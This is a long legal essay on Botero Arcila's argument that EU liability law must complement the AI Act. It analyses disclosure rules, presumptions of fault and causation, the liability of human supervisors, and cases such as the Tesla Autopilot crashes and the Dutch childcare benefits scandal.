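# Beatriz Botero Arcila on liability as a complement to the EU AI Act

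## The European rules of 2021 and 2022 and the question they left open

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that puts duties on the makers and users of AI systems before any harm occurs. Lawyers call this risk regulation. Liability law decides who must compensate the injured person after harm has occurred. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that the AI Act needs liability law to complement it. She starts by asking whether the safety driver or the manufacturer should pay when a car in "autopilot" mode hits someone. She then asks who should pay when a hiring tool overseen by an HR professional discriminates against an applicant: the developer, the company that bought the software, or the HR professional. She also asks whether anything changes when a doctor uses an AI system in a procedure, or decides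 not to.

Botero Arcila has a doctorate in law from Harvard, according to the Policing Project's profile of her, and writes on AI liability and data governance. She raised all three questions in *AI Liability in Europe* (2023), a draft written for the We Robot conference that September. The draft focuses on fundamental rights and on "the human in the loop", the person who supervises an automated system. A year later the journal *Computer Law and Security Review* published the article with a new subtitle. The published version, *AI liability in Europe* (2024), uses a law-and-economics framework to examine how liability complements risk regulation, and its abstract no longer mentions the doctor.

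### What an injured person has to prove

Most liability law in Europe is national. The EU has harmonised only product liability and parts of the liability for breaches of data protection and competition law. To identify what national laws have in common, the 2023 draft relies on the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules by legal scholars, and on a 2019 report by an expert group that the European Commission convened.

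Liability is generally based on fault. A claimant has to prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault, and that the damage would not have happened without that fault. Damage means harm to an interest the law protects. The law protects life, bodily integrity and liberty most strongly, and purely contractual interests much less. Fault usually means intent or negligence, and negligence means falling short of the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a person in that situation. The standard is higher when the activity is more dangerous, the harm is more foreseeable or the person has more expertise.

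Strict liability drops the second element, fault. A driver who damages someone's property must pay for it even if she did nothing wrong. Legislators adopted strict liability from the nineteenth century onwards, first for trains and then for motor vehicles, reasoning that whoever runs a dangerous activity and profits from it should bear the losses it causes others. The defences are narrow, mainly an unforeseeable and irresistible event or the conduct of a third party.

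Product liability is strict, so the producer pays regardless of fault, but the claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people may reasonably expect. Deciding what people may expect partly reopens the question of what the producer ought to have done. Some rules fall between fault-based and strict liability. In medical malpractice cases, for example, courts tend to make the party who controls the evidence produce it.

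Botero Arcila argues that the opacity, complexity and autonomy of AI make fault-based claims slow, expensive or hopeless to prove. She does not say that AI makes such claims impossible. Courts have long dealt with the pharmaceutical and energy industries, and because people design an automated system, choose its data and act on its results, a judge could nearly always examine someone's conduct.

Opacity means that the people who receive a system's output can't tell how it came from the inputs. Some opacity comes from commercial or state secrecy, or from a lack of technical knowledge, and disclosure and education can reduce it. Opacity can also come from the mathematics, because a machine-learning model may weigh tens of thousands of features in ways that match no human line of reasoning. Disclosing the code doesn't solve this problem. Opacity can hide even the first element, damage. From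 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a system to pick out suspicious claims for childcare benefit, and it became apparent only around 2019 that the system was singling out parents with dual nationality. Because a demand to repay a subsidy looks like routine administration, the parents who received one had little means of knowing for six years that it rested on discrimination.

Complexity comes partly from the number of parties involved. If a self-driving car hits a kerb, the fault may lie in the car's design, misread data, a bad software update or an inattentive driver. One company may have written the driving software and another supplied the maps, while road operators and other vehicles provided data. The claimant has to identify who was at fault and show what a careful company in that position would have done, which is hard in an industry with few settled standards and little openness about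 its practices. In a later report for Mozilla, *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Botero Arcila adds that such accidents often have several negligent contributors, so searching for a single culprit suits them poorly.

The third property, autonomy, is a system's capacity to produce outputs that nobody explicitly programmed. The draft notes that critics dislike the word because it suggests a will. Autonomy makes causation hard to prove. A supermarket in New Zealand offered customers an app that generated meal plans, and when some of them entered household items other than groceries, it suggested a recipe that would have made chlorine gas. If someone had followed the recipe and been injured, a lawyer would have had to connect the injury to a particular decision by the developer or the supermarket, even though nobody had written the recipe and the customer had entered the unusual ingredients.

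The three properties overlap, and each can make more than one element of a claim harder to prove. How much they matter depends on the harm. In the car case, the broken jaw is easy to prove, so the dispute is over fault and causation. The rejected job applicant may never get as far as arguing about either, because she can't see that anything unlawful happened. In 2019 the expert group found that existing law gave victims a baseline of protection, but that AI could make some justified claims harder to bring and the allocation of liability unfair or inefficient.

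### The AI Act and the two liability proposals

Liability was on the European agenda before the AI Act. Christiane Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls the European Parliament a major driver of work on the subject. Parliament passed a resolution in 2017 with a much-criticised plea for "electronic personhood", and another in October 2020 with a full draft regulation on liability for operating AI systems. The Commission nevertheless began with risk regulation. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and two liability directives in September 2022.

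The AI Act sorts systems by the risk of their intended use. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, by Grozdanovski and De Cooman, lists the levels in the proposal as unacceptable, high, limited and non-high. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk and leaves systems at the lowest level almost unregulated. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Nearly everything else in the Act concerns high-risk systems. Many of these are listed in Annex III, including tools for recruitment, admission to education and the running of critical infrastructure. The adopted Act also has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

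The main duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, has fewer. For a high-risk system the provider must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- check training data for quality and bias
- write technical documentation and keep it current
- build in automatic logging
- give deployers enough information to interpret the output
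- design the system so that people can oversee it
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out that European risk regulation of health and the environment deals with physical threats that scientists can measure, whereas the AI Act deals largely with threats to human rights, which are difficult to quantify. A claimant who has to present such a harm to a court as damage faces the same difficulty.

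None of the seven duties applies yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and the Council say that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities have placed a heavier burden on companies than expected.

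The first of the two liability proposals revised the Product Liability Directive (PLD). The original, from 1985, suits manufacturers that sell a physical object once and then lose control of it. It was unclear whether software on its own counted as a product, and the directive barely addressed systems that change through updates after the sale. The revision, which the EU adopted in 2024, extends the definition of a product to software, including AI. The proposal that Botero Arcila analysed covers death, personal injury (including psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but not interference with fundamental rights, and only natural persons can claim. The person hit by the car can therefore use the directive, but the job applicant can use it only if the discrimination also caused her harm that it covers.

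For everyone else, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD). It would have left fault-based liability to national law but made claims easier to prove, through orders to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court accepts unless the other side disproves them. It covered harm of any kind, including discrimination. Its stated aim was to give a person harmed by an AI system as good a claim as a person who suffers the same harm with no AI involved. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, which came closer than any other European text to answering the second of the three questions.

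### The thesis, and the rights in the adopted Act

Botero Arcila argues in the 2024 abstract that risk regulation alone is "rarely optimal" because corrective justice requires compensating people who are harmed, and because regulation may not give every party the best incentives to take precautions.

These reasons are independent. The first holds however well the AI Act works, because some accidents will happen even with full compliance, and fines go to the state rather than the victim. The second is a prediction about behaviour, which better-designed regulation could in principle weaken. A public compensation fund would address only the first.

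Botero Arcila supports the corrective argument by claiming that regulations like the AI Act do not offer the people they affect "any rights and little avenues to seek redress". In a footnote to the 2023 draft, she makes the same complaint, that individuals subject to AI systems have no role in the Act. This was a fair description of the 2021 proposal, but when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a month before the date of the journal issue, it contained two rights that the Commission had not proposed.

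Article 85 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any natural or legal person with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The complainant need not have been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. A good complaint may get a bad system off the market and so protect other people, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling on her case or to compensation.

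According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article gives a person the right to demand an explanation from a deployer that has taken a decision about her on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The system must be one of those listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Because the article covers decisions taken on the basis of an output, having an HR professional sign off on the result doesn't exempt an employer.

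The right to an explanation can help the rejected applicant with what she finds hardest to establish, that something went wrong at all. She can use it only against the deployer, however, so she may learn that a score counted against her without learning why the provider's model produced it. It is also uncertain whether she can use the right today. The 2026 postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it should have applied since August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that it therefore owes no explanation before then.

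So "any rights" was too strong, but "little avenues to seek redress" is still accurate. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* similarly describes the Act's rights as limited next to those in other EU laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law. The GDPR attaches liability to any infringement of its requirements, and the AI Act has no equivalent. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms*, report similar criticism from human rights organisations and consumer groups. The abstract leaves out one further route. Article 110 allows consumer organisations to enforce the AI Act through collective actions, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, but it is uncertain whether a group action on behalf of consumers would help a single job applicant.

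The legislators respond in Recital 170, published on the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, that Union and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm, and that the right to complain is additional. This is close to Botero Arcila's position, since it assumes that another body of law will provide compensation. They disagree about whether those remedies are effective. A remedy that depends on proving fault inside an opaque system may be unavailable in practice, and the member states don't agree on which harms count as damage. *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI*, on the blog AI Laws, says that harmonising the concept of damage across the EU would be tremendously difficult.

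The pedestrian and the patient get less from the new rights than the job applicant does. A car that hits a pedestrian has not taken a "decision" about her in the sense of Article 86. The EU regulates motor vehicles through rules for that sector, and the Commission is to incorporate the AI Act's high-risk requirements into them over time. Article 86 covers only the systems in Annex III, so a patient has no right to an explanation if the diagnostic tool counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The right also does not apply if the doctor overruled a correct output, because her decision was not based on that output.

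## The 2023 draft on the limits of human oversight

In each of Botero Arcila's opening questions, a person stands between the machine and the injury: the safety driver, the HR professional or the doctor. Lawmakers often put that person there on purpose. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues analysed 36 documents on AI ethics in 2020 and found calls for human control of technology in about 70% of them. The AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

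The 2023 draft argues that rules requiring human oversight have a side effect in liability law, because courts tend to blame the person supervising a system when something goes wrong. Yet research on people who work with machines suggests that she often could not have prevented the harm. Liability then deters harm poorly, because it falls on someone who can't take the necessary precautions instead of the company that can. It is also unfair, because the person who pays had little control.

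Botero Arcila relies on two sources for the claim about courts: Ryan Calo's 2016 study of American cases involving robots, and the Commission's expert group. The group observed in 2019 that national laws in Europe tend to assume the person at the front end, such as the driver, is in full control.

### Three accidents with a supervisor

Justine Hsu, a Los Angeles resident, was using Autopilot on a city street in 2019 when her Tesla swerved into a kerb. The airbag deployed so violently that it broke her jaw, knocked out teeth and damaged nerves. She sued, and her lawyer said that the car had warned her to put her hands on the wheel less than a second before the impact. Tesla replied that it had told drivers in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets, though in a video on its website it had told customers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In April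 2023 the jury found that Autopilot had not failed to perform safely, and awarded her nothing. One juror told reporters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself, and that Hsu's distraction was to blame.

The second case is the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners minutes after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (the draft gives almost 250). Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a stall seemed imminent. On the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor falsely indicated a stall, and MCAS forced the nose down 26 times in ten minutes while the pilots tried to bring it back up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the pilots' training.

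Boeing first blamed the pilots. Indonesian investigators found mistakes by the crew and by the staff who had failed to report a similar fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but held Boeing and the American aviation regulator primarily responsible. A few weeks after the Indonesian crash, and months before the Ethiopian one, Boeing had sent airlines a procedure for dealing with bad sensor data. According to Ethiopian investigators, the second crew followed it and crashed anyway, so explaining a system to its supervisor may not be enough. In 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for the Ethiopian crash and agreed that the pilots were not at fault. In return, most of the families gave up punitive damages and any further search of Boeing's files. MCAS was conventional automation rather than machine learning. The pilots couldn't understand it because Boeing hadn't told them about it, so better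 ways of explaining algorithms wouldn't have helped.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the supervisors were civil servants. The tax authority sent them the applications with the highest risk scores for manual review but did not tell them why the scores were high. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and many of them had to repay large sums. Administrative courts upheld its hard line for years and apparently never noticed that most of the cases concerned people with dual nationality. After a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, about 15,000 people received €30,000 each.

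These cases are good evidence that supervisors fail for reasons beyond their control, but weaker evidence that the law blames them. Only Hsu bore the loss. Boeing tried to blame the pilots but had to give up, and the Dutch inquiry criticised the cabinet, parliament and the courts rather than the reviewers.

### The Benavides verdict

A later Tesla case tests the claim about blame more directly. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee admitted that he had been wrong to let his phone distract him (Fortune, 2025), and he settled separately with the boyfriend and the Benavides family. According to the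 law firm Horvitz & Levy's post *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026), Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, an argument that should have won the case if courts reliably blamed the human in the loop.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla. The jurors decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. They awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

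The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to void the award or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, or about $128 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

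The verdict only partly contradicts Botero Arcila, since the jury left two thirds of the blame with the driver. The jurors' reason for blaming Tesla is also close to her argument that a badly designed system can wear down the attention of the person meant to supervise it. The case probably differs from Hsu's because of who was suing. Hsu sought damages for an accident in which she was the supervisor. Benavides and her boyfriend were bystanders, so a jury that found the driver careless would still have to decide whether Tesla was also liable to them.

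Verdicts are also a poor guide to who ends up paying, because many cases never reach one. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a Californian case about a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, killing the driver. The judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, before a jury could hear the case.

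### Why supervisors miss errors

Human oversight is based on the idea that people and machines have complementary strengths. In 1951 the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" so that designers could assign tasks accordingly. Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that these strengths don't stay fixed, because giving a task to a machine changes the work that remains for the person. When a car steers itself, for example, the driver soon has much less reason to watch the road. Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention the vigilance decrement. Mary Cummings, who studies automation, puts the limit of sustained human attention at 20 to 30 minutes.

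Botero Arcila then discusses automation bias, the tendency of people who receive recommendations from an automated system to defer to it. They may miss a problem that the system hasn't flagged, or act on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information. Time pressure and complex tasks make both errors more likely. People also show the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, and may override a highly reliable tool after seeing it make a mistake. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical could therefore replace automation bias with algorithmic aversion.

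Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that they require something people can't reliably do. The supervisor has to check the quality of a system that predicts better than she does, often by methods she can't follow. Many policies also lack a measure of success, so she has little reason not to approve the output without checking it. Green's survey compares the policies with the findings of earlier experiments, and doesn't give a rate at which supervisors fail.

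Botero Arcila also reports evidence that human oversight can work. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied American child-welfare workers who used a risk score to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Some of the scores were wrong because of a glitch, and the workers followed these less often than the correct ones. Botero Arcila attributes this to their access to the administrative data behind each case. The Dutch reviewers were given a score without reasons. The comparison suggests that a supervisor needs a second source of information at least as much as a warning about bias.

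The draft also reports a finding that is in tension with its argument. Studies found less automation bias when people had to answer for their decisions, so making supervisors liable might make them supervise better. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a related result with an economic model of who should pay when an AI system produces false output. In their model, making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and the best rule may change as the technology improves.

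Much therefore depends on whether incentives could prevent the failure. A reviewer who skims files because nobody checks her work may read them properly if she risks a lawsuit. But if her lawyer's account is right, Hsu could not have reacted in under a second, whatever the penalty. Botero Arcila's argument is strongest for failures that incentives for the supervisor could not prevent, and for cases in which the company withheld information the supervisor needed.

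### Article 14 as adopted

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The draft quotes the version that the European Parliament endorsed in June 2023, which went further than the Commission's proposal. The Commission's text required providers to design these systems so that people *can* effectively oversee them, while Parliament wanted them designed so that people *do*. Parliament also wanted the people overseeing a system to have enough AI literacy, support and authority for the job, and to "fully understand" the system's capabilities and limits.

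The adopted Act went back to the wording "can be effectively overseen", and it requires supervisors to be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. It kept the requirement for suitable interface tools and the supervisors' power to disregard an output or stop the system. Parliament's concern with the supervisor's abilities is now reflected in Article 26, which obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

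The provider is responsible for making supervision possible, and the deployer for having a suitable person do it. This division matters for liability because each can blame the other after an accident. For example, a hiring company can complain that the scores were impossible to interpret, and the software company can reply that the HR professional had no training.

The Act does name automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the provider's duty as enabling awareness of it. But awareness is a modest aim if working conditions cause the bias. An HR professional who must get through 300 applications by Friday may understand automation bias and still accept the system's ranking, and the provider has no control over the deadline her employer sets.

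### The exclusion in Recital 15

The AI Act calls for human supervision, but the proposed AI Liability Directive would have withheld its help from some claimants because a human supervisor was present. Recital 15 of the proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice to a person, who then made her own assessment and acted on it. The Commission reasoned that in such cases "it is possible to trace back the damage to a human act or omission", so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not itself a rule, though a court would probably have followed one this explicit.

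Like the legal scholar Philipp Hacker before her, Botero Arcila feared that the exclusion would make much of the directive inapplicable, because the AI Act requires human oversight of all high-risk systems. But this equates supervising a system with being advised by it. A driver watching an autopilot supervises a system that does the steering, whereas an HR professional reading a ranked list of candidates receives advice. The exclusion would therefore have mattered most in hiring, university admissions, public benefits and asylum, where the typical harm is to a fundamental right. Helping people enforce those rights was one of the directive's main aims.

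She has two objections to it. One is that it makes the claimant's task circular. To get a court to order disclosure, the rejected applicant would have to show that the directive covered her case, and so that the software had done more than advise. The best evidence of that would be the company's documents about how the software and the HR professional worked together, which are the documents she wants disclosed. A generous judge could have eased this problem. The proposal required a claimant to make her claim for damages plausible before disclosure, not to prove it, and the judge could have applied the same test to the question of coverage, though nothing in the recital required this.

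Her other objection is that a provider would gain by adding a final human decision if doing so takes a system outside the directive, even if the person only clicks "approve" and even if a more automated or more collaborative system would be safer. Botero Arcila offers this as a prediction and gives no example of a company doing it. The provider's customers might also resist such a design. According to the draft, European tort law makes a business liable for harm that its staff cause by falling short of the required standard of conduct, so a company that buys hiring software would not want its own HR professional to be the person obviously at fault. Botero Arcila allows for this in the abstract of the 2024 article, where she asks whether the *employer* of the HR professional should pay.

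The case is harder when the HR professional did nothing wrong because any careful colleague would also have followed the score. Her decision caused the rejection, so the Commission is right that the applicant can trace the damage to a human act. But a fault-based claim also requires fault, and she was not at fault. The applicant then has to show that the provider made a mistake in building the model, that the mistake led to the score, and that the score led to the decision. The directive was supposed to help with this kind of opaque causal chain, and the HR professional's decision adds another link to it.

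The Commission's reasoning works better where the human can judge the output independently. If a doctor examines the patient, reads the scan and disagrees with the software, a court can assess her decision as it would any other doctor's. The child-welfare workers with access to the case data were in a similar position. The test in Recital 15 was whether a human assessment came after the output, but it would have made more sense to ask whether the human could have noticed that the output was wrong.

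### Remedies for oversight

Botero Arcila recommended deleting the exclusion. If it stayed, she wanted at least the disclosure rules to cover people and AI systems working together, so that claimants could find out what each had contributed. Both proposals became moot when the Commission withdrew the directive.

Her advice to courts doesn't depend on it. When a defendant blames the human in the loop, she wants judges to examine whether the interface was fit for its purpose, meaning that it let that kind of user understand the situation and take control in time. In Hsu's case, the main question would have been whether an ordinary driver can take over a swerving car in less than a second, rather than whether Hsu had read the manual. A claimant could still lose on this question, since a driver who ignores a minute of warnings would have a hard time blaming the interface.

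She also wants the technical standards on human oversight to define each party's role and to account for the degree of automation and the supervisor's training and competence. In her view, pilots and machine operators should meet a stricter standard than consumers. She takes this model from Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators write detailed rules for both designers and operators.

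Botero Arcila concedes in the draft that research has not settled whether effective supervision is achievable, or how. For some tasks it may not be, and then no amount of training will make the supervisor an effective safeguard. Christiane Wendehorst's proposed rule would address this by making a business that uses AI for a sophisticated task liable for the AI as it would be for a human employee doing the same work. The rejected applicant could then claim against the hiring company even if the HR professional was blameless. Botero Arcila reports the proposal but is wary of strict liability where people and machines share control. She argues that it is hard to say which company should bear the liability, and that always making the producer pay gives deployers and users less reason to be careful.

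## How compliance with the AI Act becomes evidence in a claim for damages

Proving that a system's designers made a mistake requires evidence of how they built and tested it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep documentation and logs that contain much of this evidence, mainly so that authorities can check the system and users can avoid harm. After an accident, the same records are useful to the injured person's lawyer.

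The central observation in Botero Arcila's paper on the two liability proposals of 2022 is that the AI Act's risk-based approach "drifts over" into liability law, as she writes in an abstract. The documents the Act requires become evidence, and its requirements, together with the technical standards that spell them out, become a measure of what a careful company would have done. The drawback is that claimants come to depend on the Act, so where it imposes no duties, they may find few documents and no agreed measure of care.

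### Disclosure and causation in fault-based claims

The Act gives an injured person no right to see the documents. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) acknowledged this in Recital 16, and Article 3 would have allowed a court to order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence. Even someone still deciding whether to sue could have applied, provided that she had asked the company first and been refused, and had enough facts to make a claim plausible.

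The court could order disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set relevant to the alleged breach. It also had to take trade secrets into account, and a company could have asked the judge to restrict who saw the material. Botero Arcila therefore goes too far when she writes that developers "will no longer be able to assert confidentiality".

If a defendant had disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. The presumption would not have arisen if the defendant had refused only the claimant's own request, or if the refusal had come from a company the claimant was not suing. For example, a rejected job applicant who sued only the employer would have gained no presumption if the software company withheld its training records.

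Article 4 dealt with causation. In a case about AI, the causal chain runs from someone's fault to the system's output, and from the output to the damage. The article eased proof of the link between fault and output only. A court would presume that link if:

- the claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the fault was a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred
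- it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output
- the claimant had proved that the output led to the damage

Only five breaches of the AI Act by the provider of a high-risk system counted as fault for this purpose: poor training data, inadequate information for deployers, a design that prevented effective human oversight, insufficient accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and failure to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system immediately. The court had to consider the provider's risk management when deciding whether a breach had occurred.

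The list for deployers was shorter. It covered ignoring the instructions for using, monitoring or suspending the system, and feeding the system data irrelevant to its purpose. A deployer could also be at fault under other duties in national law, such as a duty to choose a system with particular characteristics for a particular task. Both lists refer to the Act as first proposed. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) is an update that takes account of the final Act.

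Suppose the rejected applicant sues the software company, and the court treats the score as more than advice, so Recital 15 does not exclude her claim. The company disobeys an order to disclose its training records, so the court presumes that the data fell below the required quality. If it is reasonably likely that bad data lowered her score, the court also presumes that it did. These presumptions let her establish both points without seeing the records. She still has to prove that the score led to the rejection, and the company can still show that better data would have given her the same score.

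The provider's list omitted failures to document a system or keep logs. The Commission reasoned that failing to file documents could hardly have influenced an output. That makes sense for causation, but it leaves a problem with evidence, because Article 3 covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A provider that had unlawfully kept no logs would have had none to disclose, and might also have escaped the presumption.

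A company with good documentation could also have avoided the presumption of causation by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. This exchange is fair in principle, but the proposal doesn't say whether expertise is "reasonably accessible" to a job applicant who would have to hire a machine-learning specialist to read the documentation.

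### Proof of a defect

Article 8 of the proposed Product Liability Directive allowed courts to order the defendant to disclose evidence about any product, whether or not the AI Act classed it as high-risk. According to the recitals, a defendant might have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it held.

Article 9 required courts to presume a defect if the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk that had materialised, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes. Once the claimant had established a defect, the court would presume causation if the damage was of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

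A further rule covered cases so technically complex that proof was excessively difficult. The claimant then had to show that the product had contributed to the damage, and that a defect, or its causal role, was likely. The court would presume the rest. She did not have to explain how the AI worked to show that her case was difficult. The manufacturer could rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 10 listed the defences, which the defendant had to prove. A manufacturer could show that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. This defence was unavailable if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of a safety update that it could have supplied. The manufacturer could also show that the defect resulted from complying with mandatory regulations, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the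 time.

### The Gauss car

Botero Arcila applies these rules to a hypothetical case against a carmaker, Gauss, with facts close to Justine Hsu's. A driver is using the autopilot on a European city street where this is allowed. The software fails to recognise a situation and prompts her to take over less than a second before the car hits a kerb. She is injured and sues. Gauss replies that the software worked correctly and that it had warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any moment.

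The AI Act leaves cars to the rules for their sector, so Botero Arcila assumes that those rules will impose equivalent duties. This assumption matters little for product liability, because the proposal referred to mandatory safety requirements in any Union or national law. It would have mattered more under the AI Liability Directive. Philipp Hacker, whom she cites, pointed out that the references to the Act's duties in Articles 3 and 4 of that directive would not have worked for autonomous vehicles.

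Gauss has to disclose its technical documentation, its records on the interface and its conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that it meets the legal requirements. If these documents show that the interface breached the human oversight requirement, then according to the 2023 draft "causality will be presumed" and Gauss must prove that the breach did not cause the accident. Under the proposal, the court would first presume that the car was *defective*. It would presume causation only because a collision is a typical result of handing over control too late.

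The outcome is the same for the driver, but it might differ for other claimants. If Gauss had instead left out a legally required logging device, then under the recitals, courts would have been expected to presume a defect. But a missing logging device does not typically cause a crash, so the driver would have had to prove causation some other way.

The draft also refers to non-compliance with safety *standards*. Harmonised standards are voluntary European technical standards, so departing from one is different from breaching a mandatory requirement. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but a provider may also meet them by its own method. The driver would therefore have to show that Gauss's alternative fell short of the law, not just that Gauss departed from the standard.

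If the interface conforms to the standard, Botero Arcila expects an "uphill" struggle for the claimant. She assumes that the standard will reflect both the safety people may expect and the state of technical knowledge. She adds that a good standard might rule out giving an ordinary driver less than a second to react, so a conforming car would not behave like this. The people who write the standard would then have decided much of the lawsuit in advance. In 2021, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly suggested that the real rule-making for the Act as a whole would take place in standardisation.

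The driver still has several arguments. Safety requirements are only one of the circumstances a court considers in deciding whether a product is defective. It also considers foreseeable misuse and the expectations of the intended users, who here are ordinary motorists. She could also argue that a car that steers itself into a kerb has obviously malfunctioned, however good its warning was. And because the AI Act allows many providers to assess their own conformity, the certificate may reflect only the defendant's own assessment.

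Botero Arcila also treats compliance as a defence, writing that developers and deployers will not be liable where following standards led to the harm. Article 10 was much narrower. It exempted a company only if the defect was due to mandatory regulations issued by public authorities, so a voluntary standard did not qualify. Recital 36 specifies that compliance had to be "the very reason" for the defect. Gauss could say that the law required a human supervisor, but the law did not require it to give her less than a second.

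The product liability proposal weakens one of Botero Arcila's main worries about human oversight, which is that the developer will blame the legal requirement to have a supervisor, the supervisor will blame the interface, and the victim will get nothing. Under the proposal, the developer's argument would have failed unless the rules left it no safe way to comply. The defence based on scientific knowledge would not help Gauss much either, because the standard was the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and the limits of human attention were well known.

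Suppose that the driver was looking at her phone. Article 12 allowed a court to reduce or reject the manufacturer's liability if the injured person's fault had also caused the damage. Botero Arcila expects a reduction but thinks the manufacturer would most likely still owe something. The driver's best reply is that no one could have reacted in time, so the phone made no difference. Gauss would answer that someone with her hands on the wheel might have held the car straight. If the driver was instead paying attention but failed to hold the car straight, she was not at fault and the court could not reduce her compensation.

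A bystander would be in a stronger position, because under the same article a third party's carelessness did not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. On the facts of the Benavides case, George McGee's search for his phone would not have reduced what the manufacturer owed the victims. The manufacturer would have had to seek a contribution from McGee under national law.

### Compliance in a negligence claim

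In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the defendant fell short of the standard of care. The Commission's expert group distinguished that standard from the safety and quality standards that legislators and technical bodies write. Botero Arcila accepts the distinction but thinks it "inescapable" that courts will partly rely on technical standards to decide what the standard of care required.

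A breach of the Act is good evidence of fault only if it relates to the harm, and even then it doesn't prove damage or causation. For example, a provider's failure to send a form to an authority does little to explain why its system injured someone.

Compliance is evidence that the provider took care, but a court has reasons not to treat it as conclusive. A standard covers a category of systems and can't anticipate every use. The provider may have learned of a danger after the assessment, for example from customers who complained that its hiring tool misread foreign qualifications. As Botero Arcila points out, a high-risk system can comply with the Act and still violate fundamental rights. A deployer that followed the instructions may still have been careless in choosing that system for the task.

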